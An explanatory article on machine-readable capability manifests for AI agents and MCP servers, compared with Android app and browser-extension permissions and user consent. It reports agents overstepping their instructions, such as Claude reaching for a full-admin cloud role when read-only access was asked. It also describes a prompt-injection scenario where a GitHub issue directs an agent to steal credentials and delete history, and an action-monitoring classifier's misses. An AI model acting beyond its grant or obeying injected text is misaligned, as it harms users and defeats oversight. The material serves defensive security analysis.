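# Machine-readable capability manifests for AI agents

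## What a capability manifest declares

A capability manifest is a machine-readable file that lists the kinds of access its author says a piece of software needs. Typical entries are reading files, calling network hosts, using stored credentials and starting other programs. Phone apps have included such files for well over a decade, and browser extensions and containers (packaged programs that run apart from the rest of a machine) use similar ones. More recently, researchers and developers have proposed manifests for AI agents. An agent's needs are harder to list because nobody specifies beforehand exactly what it will do.

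The word "capability" can be confusing here because most writing on AI uses it for what a model can do, such as proving theorems or finding software flaws. In a manifest, a capability is always a kind of access. A model's skill at a task is its ability. The distinction matters because a model can have either one without the other.

### Agents, tools, servers, skills and registries

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a step limit.

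A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a shell command. An agent acts on files, networks and accounts through its tools, so a manifest lists what the tools need to access and omits the model.

The most widely used way to connect tools to an agent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. Some MCP servers are remote services, but many are small programs that the agent's own application starts on the user's laptop. The application first requests the server's list of tools. In the current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the sample entry for a weather tool consists of a name, a one-line description, an icon and a single text argument for the place. The entry shows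 how to call the tool but not which hosts it contacts. The specification also requires servers to declare "capabilities", but it uses the word for protocol features, such as whether a server will notify the application when its list of tools changes.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. According to Pirch and colleagues, a skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the tool calls at run time. They call it a common misconception that a skill is a fixed workflow.

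Users find servers and skills in registries, which are public catalogues. The official MCP Registry holds no code. Each entry points to a package stored elsewhere and gives instructions for launching it, as Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to the package archives and downstream marketplaces. The project's launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), described the contents as the maintainers' "self-reported information". A registry entry is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but weak evidence of what the server accesses.

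### One agent and five sets of access

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pairs manifests for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers with a mechanism that enforces them. One of its examples is an agent that writes documentation for a code repository. The agent has a file server, which reads and writes files, and a fetch server, which takes a web address and returns the page as text. When the user names a source folder and asks for documentation, the agent reads the code, looks up a library that the code uses, and writes a README file. Both servers exist as published code, but the MCP project offers its versions as teaching examples and warns that they are not production-ready.

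The file server's manifest lists reading and writing files, and the fetch server's manifest lists outgoing network access. Five different sets of access relate to these three entries, and most confusion about manifests comes from mistaking one set for another.

| Set | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N, needed | Access the task requires | Read the source folder, write one README, load pages from one documentation site |
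| D, declared | Access the manifests list | Read files, write files, make outgoing connections |
| G, granted | Access the user or operator gives | Read the source folder, write the README, contact the documentation site |
| U, used | Access the software exercises in a given run | Say, forty source files, two web pages and the README |
| R, reachable | Access the running programs could exercise | With no isolation, every file the user's account can open and every host the laptop can contact |

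(The operator is whoever runs the agent and decides what it may reach. Here the user and the operator are the same person.)

Some rows of the table are more specific than others. A manifest names kinds of access, while a task needs particular files and hosts. Comparing the sets requires either treating an entry such as "read files" as covering every file or reducing the other sets to kinds of access.

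Over-declaration is D minus N, the access that a manifest lists but the task does not require. Its size depends on whether access is counted by kind or by resource. The example has none by kind, because the task needs all three kinds that the manifests list, but a very large amount by resource, because "read files" covers the private keys in the user's home folder as well as the source code. Any published rate of over-declaration therefore depends on which of these the researchers counted. If the fetch server's supplier also lists reading environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for online services, in case a later version needs them, that is over-declaration by either count. The extra line becomes harmful when a user who trusts the manifest grants everything on it.

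Under-declaration is the reverse: a capability is in U or R but not in D. A program cannot use what it cannot reach, so U always lies within R, and R minus D covers both cases. It is still useful to consider U minus D separately, because it contains only what the program has actually done without declaring it. If a fetch server opens a file and its manifest lists no file access, a good enough log will show it. R minus D also includes what the program could do but hasn't done. No log of past behaviour will show that exposure, and its size depends mostly on how the operator runs the software. A fetch server that does only what its manifest declares can still have a huge R minus D on an unprotected laptop, through no fault of its vendor.

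A manifest can also leave out something the task needs (N minus D). If the manifest is enforced, the task then fails and somebody notices quickly; otherwise the omission has no effect.

### Why a declaration does not limit reach

If nothing enforces the two manifests, the servers will run as before even if every line is deleted from both and the agent is restarted. The user account the servers run under, the firewall, and any credentials on the machine determine R. Editing D changes none of these, so nothing about R can be inferred from D.

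This is the ordinary situation for MCP servers on a laptop. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the application starts a local server as a subprocess, both may run with equivalent privileges, and the channel between them "is not a sandbox" (an environment that confines a program). *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) notes that Android's operating system checks permissions when an app accesses a resource, whereas MCP servers have no such layer underneath them.

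*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a hypothetical scenario close to the repository example. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, send the contents to an outside address and delete the repository's history. The agent runs with the developer's own privileges, so every step goes through as an ordinary local action, and the logs record what look like legitimate tool calls. The scenario illustrates that N can be tiny while R is the whole machine, and that hostile text can move U from N towards R mid-task.

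The reference servers show the same gap on a smaller scale. A copy of the fetch server's documentation, Conare's *Fetch MCP Server*, includes a warning that the server can access local and internal network addresses, so a tool for reading web pages might also open a company's internal wiki. The file server restricts itself to a list of folders that the user provides at launch, but this protection depends on the server's own code being correct. Older versions matched folder names by their beginnings, so permission for a folder named "project" could also open a neighbouring folder named "project-private". GitLab's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem vulnerability allows for path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* describes the flaw, which was fixed in version 2025.7.1.

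Enforcement means a mechanism outside the software that blocks whatever nobody granted. Suppose such a mechanism starts each server with no access and opens only the source folder, the README and the documentation site. Then R lies within G. If the user can grant only what the manifests list, G lies within D. Put together, R lies within D, and the manifest has become a real upper limit. The enforcement does the limiting, though. An operator could build the same walls with no manifest at all, and what the manifest would add is a starting point for deciding where to put them. (Least privilege, the principle that software should hold only the access its job requires, amounts to getting R down to N.)

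Tool annotations in MCP are optional hints, such as "this tool only reads data". A server can carry the read-only hint and still delete files, so MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

According to the same post, data theft becomes easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In the repository example, the file server provides the private data. The fetch server provides the other two, because web pages can contain hostile instructions and a web address can carry stolen text out. Better manifests for single servers would not solve this problem, because the risk comes from the combination. The operator has to read the manifests for each session together to see what the agent can do.

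### Access and ability

If two models have the same two servers, manifests and grants, the weaker one might produce a README that restates the function names, while the stronger one might explain the design properly and might also notice an exploitable flaw in the code. D, G and R are identical in both cases. U differs, but the more important difference is what each model can do with the access it uses.

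Pirch and colleagues give a reason to expect this even when the instructions are also fixed: the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the surrounding context and the task. Chen and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used the coding agent Claude Code, with tools connected through MCP, for espionage against roughly thirty targets in September 2025. A coding agent's manifest would presumably list the same access to files, a shell and the network whether the user was a web developer or a spy.

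When an operator swaps in a more capable model, the existing manifests remain as accurate as before, but the worst thing that could happen within the same access limits changes. The limits still matter, because even a very capable model that can read one folder but has no network connection cannot mail that folder to anyone.

### Documents that people mistake for manifests

Several other files describe agents or use the word "permission", and it helps to compare them by who writes each one, who reads it and what it can be used to decide.

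An agent card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that agents use to hand work to one another. Whoever runs an agent writes its card, and other agents and their developers read it to find somewhere to send a task. The card lists the agent's address, services and login method, and can specify the form a request should take. It does not have to list what the agent can access while fulfilling that request. For example, a card for the documentation agent would say that it documents repositories, but would not have to mention the file server or the folders that server can open.

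*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, which website owners would publish to tell visiting agents what they may do on the site. It is modeled on robots.txt, the text file that sites have used since 1994 to give instructions to search-engine crawlers. An agent finds the new file at a standard address or through a link in the page. The file contains rules that software can check, each naming an action, the page elements it applies to, and whether the site allows it, with optional conditions. One sample rule lets agents click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, and another requires human confirmation before an agent follows a link. The file also contains guidelines in ordinary language, such as adding "_bot" to the username when creating an account. It can also point agents to a programming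 interface that the site's owner would prefer them to use.

In terms of the five sets, agent-permissions.json is closest to a grant, though it comes from a third party who does not control the agent. It holds no information about what the agent needs or can reach, and it is non-enforceable by design. An agent's browser software can check the mechanical rules before each click, but only if the agent's developer builds that in and leaves it on. Marro and colleagues argue that the file could let sites stop blocking all agents and concentrate on the ones that break the rules. Their argument rests on a suspicion that many agents would comply if they had the chance, as the large search crawlers mostly do, but they concede that data scrapers often ignore robots.txt. Compliance can also be easy to turn off. The fetch server obeys robots.txt by default when the model makes a request, but a single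 launch option disables this, according to PyPI's *Fetch MCP Server*. A hostile site could also use the ordinary-language guidelines to slip instructions to the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text.

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model, usually at release, for customers, researchers and regulators. It gives evidence of the model's ability and behaviour under test conditions, such as how well it finds software flaws or how often hidden instructions in a web page mislead it. The developer cannot know which folders users will later open to the model, so a system card cannot establish what a particular agent can access. A manifest can declare that access, but it cannot establish how the model will behave with it.

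The usefulness of a manifest of an agent's own needs depends on three questions. The first is whether vendors should publish it, since an unenforced list may reassure users more than it protects them. The second is who verifies it. D usually comes from the same party that wrote the code, so checking it means establishing N, U or R independently. The third is what happens when an update changes what a server does but the user's approval still refers to the old list.

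## Mobile app permissions and what user consent achieves

Android, Google's phone operating system, blocks an app from protected data unless the app's manifest lists the access and somebody has granted it. MCP servers on a laptop lack this layer of enforcement. The phone's owner grants the more sensitive kinds of access, so Android is also a good place to study how much protection user consent provides.

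### How Android handles a permission

Every Android app contains a file called AndroidManifest.xml, in which the developer declares each permission that the app might request. An app that takes photos and finds nearby shops could have a manifest like this:

```xml
<manifest ...>
  <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA"/>
  <uses-permission android:name="android.permission.ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION"/>
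  <application ...> ... </application>
</manifest>
```

Each Android permission has a protection level, which determines who grants it. According to *Permissions on Android*, in Google's developer documentation, "normal" permissions carry very little risk, and the system grants them at installation. It also grants "signature" permissions at installation, but only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission. "Dangerous" permissions, such as those for the camera, contacts and location, need the user's approval. A few especially powerful kinds of access, such as drawing over other apps, have their own switches in the phone's settings.

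Before Android 6.0 (2015), users saw a list of permissions before installing an app and could only accept them all or cancel. Since then, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* tells developers to wait until the user starts something that needs the access. Android 10 made background location access a separate manifest entry. Android 11 added an "Only this time" button for location, the microphone and the camera, which gives access while the app is on screen and usually for a short time afterwards. It also made a second refusal final, so an app can no longer keep asking until the user gives in.

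Android 11 also began removing dangerous permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend this to phones running Android 6.0 or later. By default, automatic removal applies only to apps built for Android 11 or later. Some company-managed apps are exempt, and an app that works mainly in the background can ask the user to turn the feature off. Removing a permission shrinks set G but leaves set D unchanged. The manifest still lists the camera, for example, and the app can ask for it again.

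A user's answer to a permission request matters only if the app can't ignore it. Android runs each app under its own Linux user ID, so by default an app can open only its own files. When an app requests the user's contacts, for example, a library inside the app passes the request to a separate system process, which checks whether the app has permission. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) explains that the check has to happen there because an app can bypass any check in its own copy of the library but can't alter the system process. For internet access and shared storage, the Linux kernel does the check instead. An app without the permission typically gets a SecurityException error, according to *Android permissions for system developers*.

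An app can't obtain a permission that its manifest omits, so D limits G, and G limits R. AgentBound applies this arrangement to MCP servers. By contrast, in the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

Apple uses both entitlements and user prompts. Entitlements are rights, such as the use of iCloud storage, that become part of an app's code signature. Some require Apple's approval. For the camera, contacts or location, iOS asks the user, and the developer has to supply a "purpose string", a sentence in the prompt that gives the reason for the request. Android's dialog names the permission but gives no reason, so developers have to explain the request on a separate screen in the app. A purpose string gives the user more information, but the phone can't check whether what the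 developer wrote is true.

### Over-declaration

Enforcement limits an app to the permissions in its manifest, but the manifest can request more than the app needs. Felt and colleagues measured this in 2011 with a tool called Stowaway. Google's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 functions, so they first worked out which functions need which permissions. They modified Android 2.2 to record every permission check, ran tests covering 85% of its programming interface, and found 1,259 functions with permission requirements. Stowaway then analyzed an app's compiled code, calculated the largest set of permissions the code could use, and compared that set with the manifest.

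Of 900 apps, most of them popular free ones, Stowaway flagged 323 (36%) as declaring at least one permission they didn't need. A manual check of 40 other apps found that three of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them were false positives, a rate of 7%. Among the over-declaring apps whose code Stowaway could fully trace, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Many of the unnecessary permission requests looked like mistakes. Some developers had copied bad advice from message boards or left in permissions that they had used for testing. Of the apps that asked for the camera without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which holds the permission itself. But developers also had an incentive to request permissions that only a later version might need, because Android did not automatically install updates that requested more permissions.

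The figure of roughly one-third probably understates what a user would consider unnecessary. Stowaway counted a permission as needed if any code in the app could use it. If a flashlight app contained an advertising library that collected the phone's location, Stowaway would count the location permission as needed, although nobody needs it to turn on a light. It compared D with everything the code could do, which is much more than N for a person who just wants a flashlight. Stowaway also counted by kind of access, so it would not flag an app that declared the whole address book but needed only one contact.

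### Access that the permission system missed

Android had no central checkpoint for permissions. Whoever wrote a function that returned protected data had to put the check in the right place, and sometimes they didn't. Felt and colleagues tested 62 of the system's data stores and found that 18, all of which held media, required no permission for any of the operations they tried.

Grace, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Capability Leaks in Android-based Smartphones*, examined eight flagship phones for a related problem, in which an app uses a protected function without holding the permission for it. This can happen when other software on the phone holds the permission and carries out requests from any app.

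Apps could also infer protected data from access that sounded harmless. For the field study *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded every request for location data on 36 people's phones. A third of the requests were for the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is. Most of the others went to a system component that can identify nearby cell towers. Android displayed its location icon only when an app used the GPS sensor, which happened in 0.04% of the requests.

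Later versions of Android require a media permission to browse the photo library and a location permission to scan for Wi-Fi networks, so these gaps are mostly historical. They still show that R can extend beyond D even with real enforcement. Someone searching a manifest for location permissions in 2014 would not have known to worry about the Wi-Fi entry.

### Whether users noticed and understood

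*Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reports two studies of whether people paid attention to permission requests when Android still showed them at installation. The first was an online survey of 308 Android users in September 2011. For the second, the researchers watched 25 people install apps on their own phones the next month. These participants did not know that the study was about security.

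In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people observed, 4 (17%) looked at permissions, 10 knew about the permissions screen but skipped it, and 10 did not know it existed. The observed group is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%), but the two different methods produced nearly the same figure. Three of the people who skipped the screen said they used to read it and had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time, so users had little reason to treat any one warning as unusual.

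Understanding was worse. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though just over half of all answers included at least one correct option. The researchers asked people in the observed group a simpler question, whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

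Eleven of the wrong answers came from people who thought their app could send texts when it couldn't. Some assumed that an app with network access could also send texts. To avoid this mistake, they would have had to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and that this app didn't have it. Android had more than a hundred permissions, so hardly anyone could read an app's list and infer what was missing. The researchers made a similar mistake. They wrote a quiz question assuming that the camera permission gave no access to stored photos, and later discovered that every app could see and edit those photos with or without it.

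Even so, a fifth of the observed group both knew about the permissions and understood them fairly well, and about a quarter had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that a careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This is a decent argument for publishing a manifest that most people will never read, but only if those who do read it can warn the others.

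### Whether people wanted what they had approved

In the field study by Wijesekera and colleagues, apps requested protected resources 27 million times in a week, or more than 100,000 times per person per day. For 75% of the requests, the user had no indication that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off.

Afterwards the participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. Blocking had no consequences in the survey, so they might well have blocked fewer requests if doing so had stopped the app from working. Still, Android 4.1 treated all of these requests as approved, because accepting the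 list at installation covered all later use.

The study also explains why asking on first use, which iOS already did and Android was about to adopt, solves only part of the problem. A person who lets a map app see their location while looking for a restaurant doesn't learn whether the app will check it again at night. Android added a separate background permission four years later and one-time grants five years later, and both address this fairly directly.

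All of these measurements come from versions of Android that hardly anyone uses now, and the installation screen that 17% of people looked at no longer controls dangerous permissions. The percentages therefore don't apply to current phones, but the reasons behind them are more durable, and the 2026 research on coding agents has found some of the same ones.

### What a person must know for approval to mean anything

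In *The Android Platform Security Model*, Google engineers Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) describe Android as a system of consent, in which an action should go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. They specify in a footnote that "consent" here refers to technical methods of declaring or enforcing a party's intent, not to the legal standard. In this technical sense, a tap on "Allow" is consent even if the user didn't realize they were granting a permission.

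Consent in the ordinary sense also requires people to realise that they are making a decision, which 10 of the 24 people in the 2012 study did not. They need to know what the access does and doesn't cover, when it will happen and why. They also need some idea of what could go wrong, which is why Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources. "Full internet access" is accurate, but most people can't tell from it what they stand to lose. Finally, refusal must be a real option, whereas before Android 6.0 it meant giving up the app.

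A manifest can help meet only some of these conditions. It can list the kinds of access and, if the system enforces the manifest, their limits. It usually can't show what will happen to the data afterwards. Store privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves, are supposed to cover that. Nobody could meet these conditions for 100,000 requests a day, so any workable system has to get approval for whole classes of action or let something other than the user decide.

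### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Coding agents have the same problem in a harder form. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. An Android prompt concerns one of a fixed set of permissions, but a shell command can do almost anything, and the user may have to work out what it does in the middle of another task.

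A widely repeated figure is that users approve 93% of such prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), for example, attributes it to "one vendor". The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature that launched in March 2026. The post gives no sample size, dates or breakdown by type of action. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

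A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. How people respond to a harmful command is a better test, and Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

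The testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Some of that drop could reflect which testers reached fifty prompts, but it is consistent with fatigue and with the behavior of the Android users in 2012 who had stopped reading warnings. The testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts. Even if the true overall refusal rate were three times as high, people would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

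Anthropic reports that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either using the mode that skips permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. For these users, the prompts ended up widening G.

Even people who read a permission request carefully may not understand what they are approving. In one incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that gives full administrative control of the account. A person approving that command would have had to know what the role includes. People had the same trouble with Android's list of permissions, and the cloud provider's list is far longer.

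### Fewer prompts, better timing and defaults

Prompting for fewer permissions isn't enough by itself, even if the problem is badly designed prompts rather than consent. Felt and colleagues argued in 2012 that Android should hide low-risk warnings because they teach people to ignore the serious ones. Later work by Felt and others, which Wijesekera and colleagues built on, concluded that only 16% of Android's permissions need a prompt while the app is running. But apps in the field study used those few permissions to obtain sensitive data about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, so the system would still show far too many prompts if it asked every time.

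Changing when users are asked for approval seems more promising. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people presumably reject many plans for being bad rather than unsafe. But a plan describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's own goal, so someone who couldn't evaluate a shell command can often tell that they never asked for the database to change. Users also have far fewer plans to read than permission requests.

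The third option is to stop asking in most cases and rely on a default. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit its current project without asking. A second model, called a classifier, checks most other actions against the user's request and blocks any that look dangerous or unauthorised. In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

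The classifier also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. A model therefore still has to judge what the user agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but the experiment suggests that few reviewers read every prompt.

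A default can also be a fixed limit. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent's owner set an outer boundary in advance. The agent starts with little access and can obtain more within that boundary for a limited time, with a penalty that its planning software can take into account. This resembles Android's one-time grants, except that the owner makes one decision about the boundary instead of dozens while the agent works. They leave open how well this design would work in practice. The owner would also need to know how wide to draw the boundary, and could start from a reliable manifest of the agent's needs.

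## Browser extension permissions and consent to updates

Browser extensions update automatically, so a user who approves one today may be running quite different code next month. Chrome and Firefox therefore ask for approval again when an update requests more access. This works fairly well for those updates, but some of the worst extension incidents involved updates that requested no new access.

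### What a Chrome extension declares

Every Chrome extension contains a manifest.json file, and the current version of the format is Manifest V3. Google's *Declare permissions* describes the fields that deal with access. The "permissions" field lists API permissions, fixed names such as `bookmarks` or `storage` that each give the extension access to a particular group of browser functions. The "host_permissions" field lists the websites where the extension can, for example, read cookies, monitor network requests or insert scripts into a page. It uses match patterns, which are web addresses with wildcards, so `https://*.google.com/*` covers every Google site. The "content_scripts" field lists sites where the extension's scripts run automatically.

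Two more fields, "optional_permissions" and "optional_host_permissions", list access that the extension might request while it is running. Optional access is in set D from the start but enters set G only if the user agrees.

Unlike the other permissions, `activeTab` gives an extension temporary access to the page the user is looking at, and only after the user invokes the extension, such as by clicking its icon. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, an internal guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, the extension can then run scripts in that tab, see its address and capture an image of it. The access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another page.

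### One site or every site

Suppose a developer writes an extension that converts recipes on one cooking site to metric units:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Metric Recipes",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "scripting"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"]
}
```

Before installing an extension that converts cups to millilitres on recipes.example, the user sees a warning that it can read and change their data on that site. If the developer replaces the recipes.example pattern in the manifest with `*://*/*`, the warning changes to "Read and change all your data on all websites." The extension may still only convert cups to millilitres, but it can now read the user's email and bank statements. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions*, a help page for users, rates this as a "medium" alert and gives bank accounts and Facebook as examples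 of what the extension could read. The "high" rating is for software that can also access the data on the user's computer.

Neither `storage` nor `scripting` adds a line to the warning. Google's *Permissions list* gives the warning text for each API permission, and many have none. Some of those without a warning sound alarming, such as `cookies` and `webRequest` (which monitors network traffic), but they depend on host permissions, which do produce one. Chrome also merges overlapping warnings. The `tabs` permission normally adds "Read your browsing history", but not if the extension can already read every page. The user therefore sees a summary of D, and two rather different manifests can produce the same summary. Five API permissions, including those for recording a tab and controlling the browser's proxy settings, display the same sentence about all websites.

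Host patterns still let a developer declare access more precisely than Android's manifest does, since Metric Recipes can name its one site. But Chrome ignores anything after the site's name in a host permission, so a request for only the dinner recipes would cover the breakfast recipes too.

The developer could also replace the host permission with `activeTab`. The extension would then work on any cooking site without a warning at installation, but the user would have to click the icon on each page. For someone who converts two recipes a week, this is probably the best of the three designs.

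Chrome also lets users narrow the list of sites after installation. If Metric Recipes requests every website and the user allows only recipes.example, the extension gets access only to recipes.example. If the user allows more sites than the manifest requests, the extension doesn't get access to the extra ones. In terms of the five sets, Chrome keeps R within both D and G for everything its permissions cover.

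### Which updates need approval

According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Chrome compares warning messages rather than lists of permissions, so it disables the extension only if the permissions the new version requires produce a message that the permissions the user has already granted do not. The table applies Chromium's rules to some typical updates.

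| Change in the update | Does Chrome disable the extension? |
|---|---|
| Adds `bookmarks` to an extension that never had it | Yes |
| Adds a website that its existing patterns don't cover | Yes |
| Adds `storage`, which has no warning | No |
| Adds maps.google.com when it can already access all Google sites | No |
| Adds `topSites` (most visited pages) when it already has `history` | No |
| Adds any optional permission | No, but the user has to agree when the extension requests it |
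| Makes an optional permission required | Only for users who hadn't already granted it |
| Restores a permission that an earlier version dropped | Only for users who never granted it |
| Changes the code and leaves the permissions alone | No |

Google's documentation says at one point that adding or changing host patterns "will also trigger a warning", but the Google Maps case is an exception.

Chrome keeps a record of every permission a user has granted to an extension, unless the user revokes it, separately from the permissions the extension has now. The same update can therefore affect users differently. Suppose version 1 of an extension requires access to bookmarks, version 2 drops it and version 3 requires it again. People who installed version 1 get version 3 without a prompt, while Chrome disables the extension for people who started with version 2. Version 2's manifest correctly shows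 that the extension can't access bookmarks, but it doesn't show that some users have already approved that access.

Chrome can also prompt users to approve an extension's permissions again when those permissions haven't changed. It syncs the version number that a user approved from one device to another, but not the permissions themselves. If a second device installs a newer version than the one on record, Chrome can't determine whether that version requires more access, so it disables the extension as a precaution.

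A browser maker can also change what an old approval covers. In Firefox, permission to access data on all websites used to include local files opened in the browser, which hardly anyone would guess from the wording. Mozilla's *Firefox 153 WebExtensions API updates* (2026) announced a separate permission for local files, which is off by default even for extensions already installed. Mozilla warned developers that file access would stop working for existing users until they turned on the new permission. G therefore shrank for everyone without any change to the extensions' manifests. Chrome already had a separate switch for local files.

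### What asking again costs developers

An honest developer can lose many users when an update requires new consent. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that added control over website settings. Chrome's warning for that permission mentions cookies, JavaScript, location, microphone and camera in a single sentence. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days. It averaged about 700 uninstalls a day, so the loss equaled roughly ten weeks of ordinary uninstalls.

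Some of the 50,000 lost users may have ignored the warning rather than read it and decided against it, because Chrome leaves the extension off until someone acts. This is a good default for security, since a Chrome user who ignores the notice is left with an extension that can't do anything, whereas a coding-agent user who clicks through prompts without reading them approves dangerous commands along with safe ones.

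But the same default gives developers the incentive that Felt and colleagues found on Android, to ask for everything at the start. If the first version of Metric Recipes requests access to all websites, the developer can add a hundred cooking sites later without prompting users. The developer risks losing existing users with every new site if the first version requests only one. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) considered restoring access to all secure websites for an extension that ran on search pages, because Firefox was only starting to introduce prompts for updates and most users still wouldn't see one.

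Google recommends optional permissions partly because they make upgrades easier, since adding one never disables the extension. The developer can also explain the request when the user turns on the feature that needs it. In 2019 Google also told developers, on the Chromium Blog, to switch to narrower permissions where possible. Both recommendations are sensible, but a developer who wants to avoid prompts altogether still does better by requesting broad access in version 1.

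### Updates that needed no new permission

On December 24, 2024, an employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven received a phishing email about the company's Chrome extension. The link led to a real Google consent screen, where the employee authorized an app called "Privacy Policy Extension", which let the attackers publish new versions of Cyberhaven's extension. They added their own code to a clean copy and uploaded it, and it passed the Chrome Web Store's review.

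About 400,000 people used Cyberhaven's extension. For roughly 25 hours, starting early on December 25, any of their browsers that checked for updates could install the malicious version, which mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts. The extension already had broad access because Cyberhaven's product monitors company data as it moves through websites, and the attackers could work within that access. The same campaign compromised dozens of other extensions.

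In the other case, the vendor released the update itself. Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension, had about six million Chrome users in 2025. According to the security company Koi, which described the change that December, version 5.5.0 began recording users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots on July 9, 2025, and did so even when the VPN was off. People who had installed the extension to protect their privacy received the update automatically.

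In both cases the software began using its existing access for something else. U changed, but it stayed within the D that users had already approved, so a comparison of the old and new permissions would have found nothing to ask about. Re-consent detects growth in declared access. It can't detect a new purpose or a new owner, and a user who approves access to all websites is in effect trusting whoever controls the next version. (MCP servers can also change after approval.)

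A narrow manifest protects against this better than a second prompt does. If the attackers had hijacked the one-site version of Metric Recipes, they could have interfered with recipes, but they would have needed a new host permission to read anything on Facebook, and Chrome would have disabled the extension. Google likewise tells developers that permissions help to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension. The incentive to request broad access early is therefore more serious than it looks, because an attacker who later takes over the developer's account also avoids the prompts.

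### Declaring what leaves the browser

Firefox now requires an extension's manifest to state which kinds of personal data the extension collects or transmits, as well as the access it needs. Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission* defines transmission as any collection, use or sharing of data outside the extension or the local browser. There are eleven categories of personal data, including browsing activity, website content, passwords and other login details, and personal communications. A twelfth category covers technical data such as crash reports.

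The difference from ordinary permissions is clearest in a case like this one, shortened from Mozilla's own example:

```json
"permissions": ["bookmarks", "<all_urls>"],
"browser_specific_settings": {
  "gecko": {
    "data_collection_permissions": { "required": ["none"] }
  }
}
```

An extension can have permission to read the user's bookmarks and every page they visit, yet declare that it collects no data. Mozilla confirmed to a developer on its forum that this is allowed as long as the extension sends no data to an outside server. A spelling checker that runs entirely on the user's computer might fit this description. If its manifest listed only ordinary permissions, it would look the same as an extension that uploads every page.

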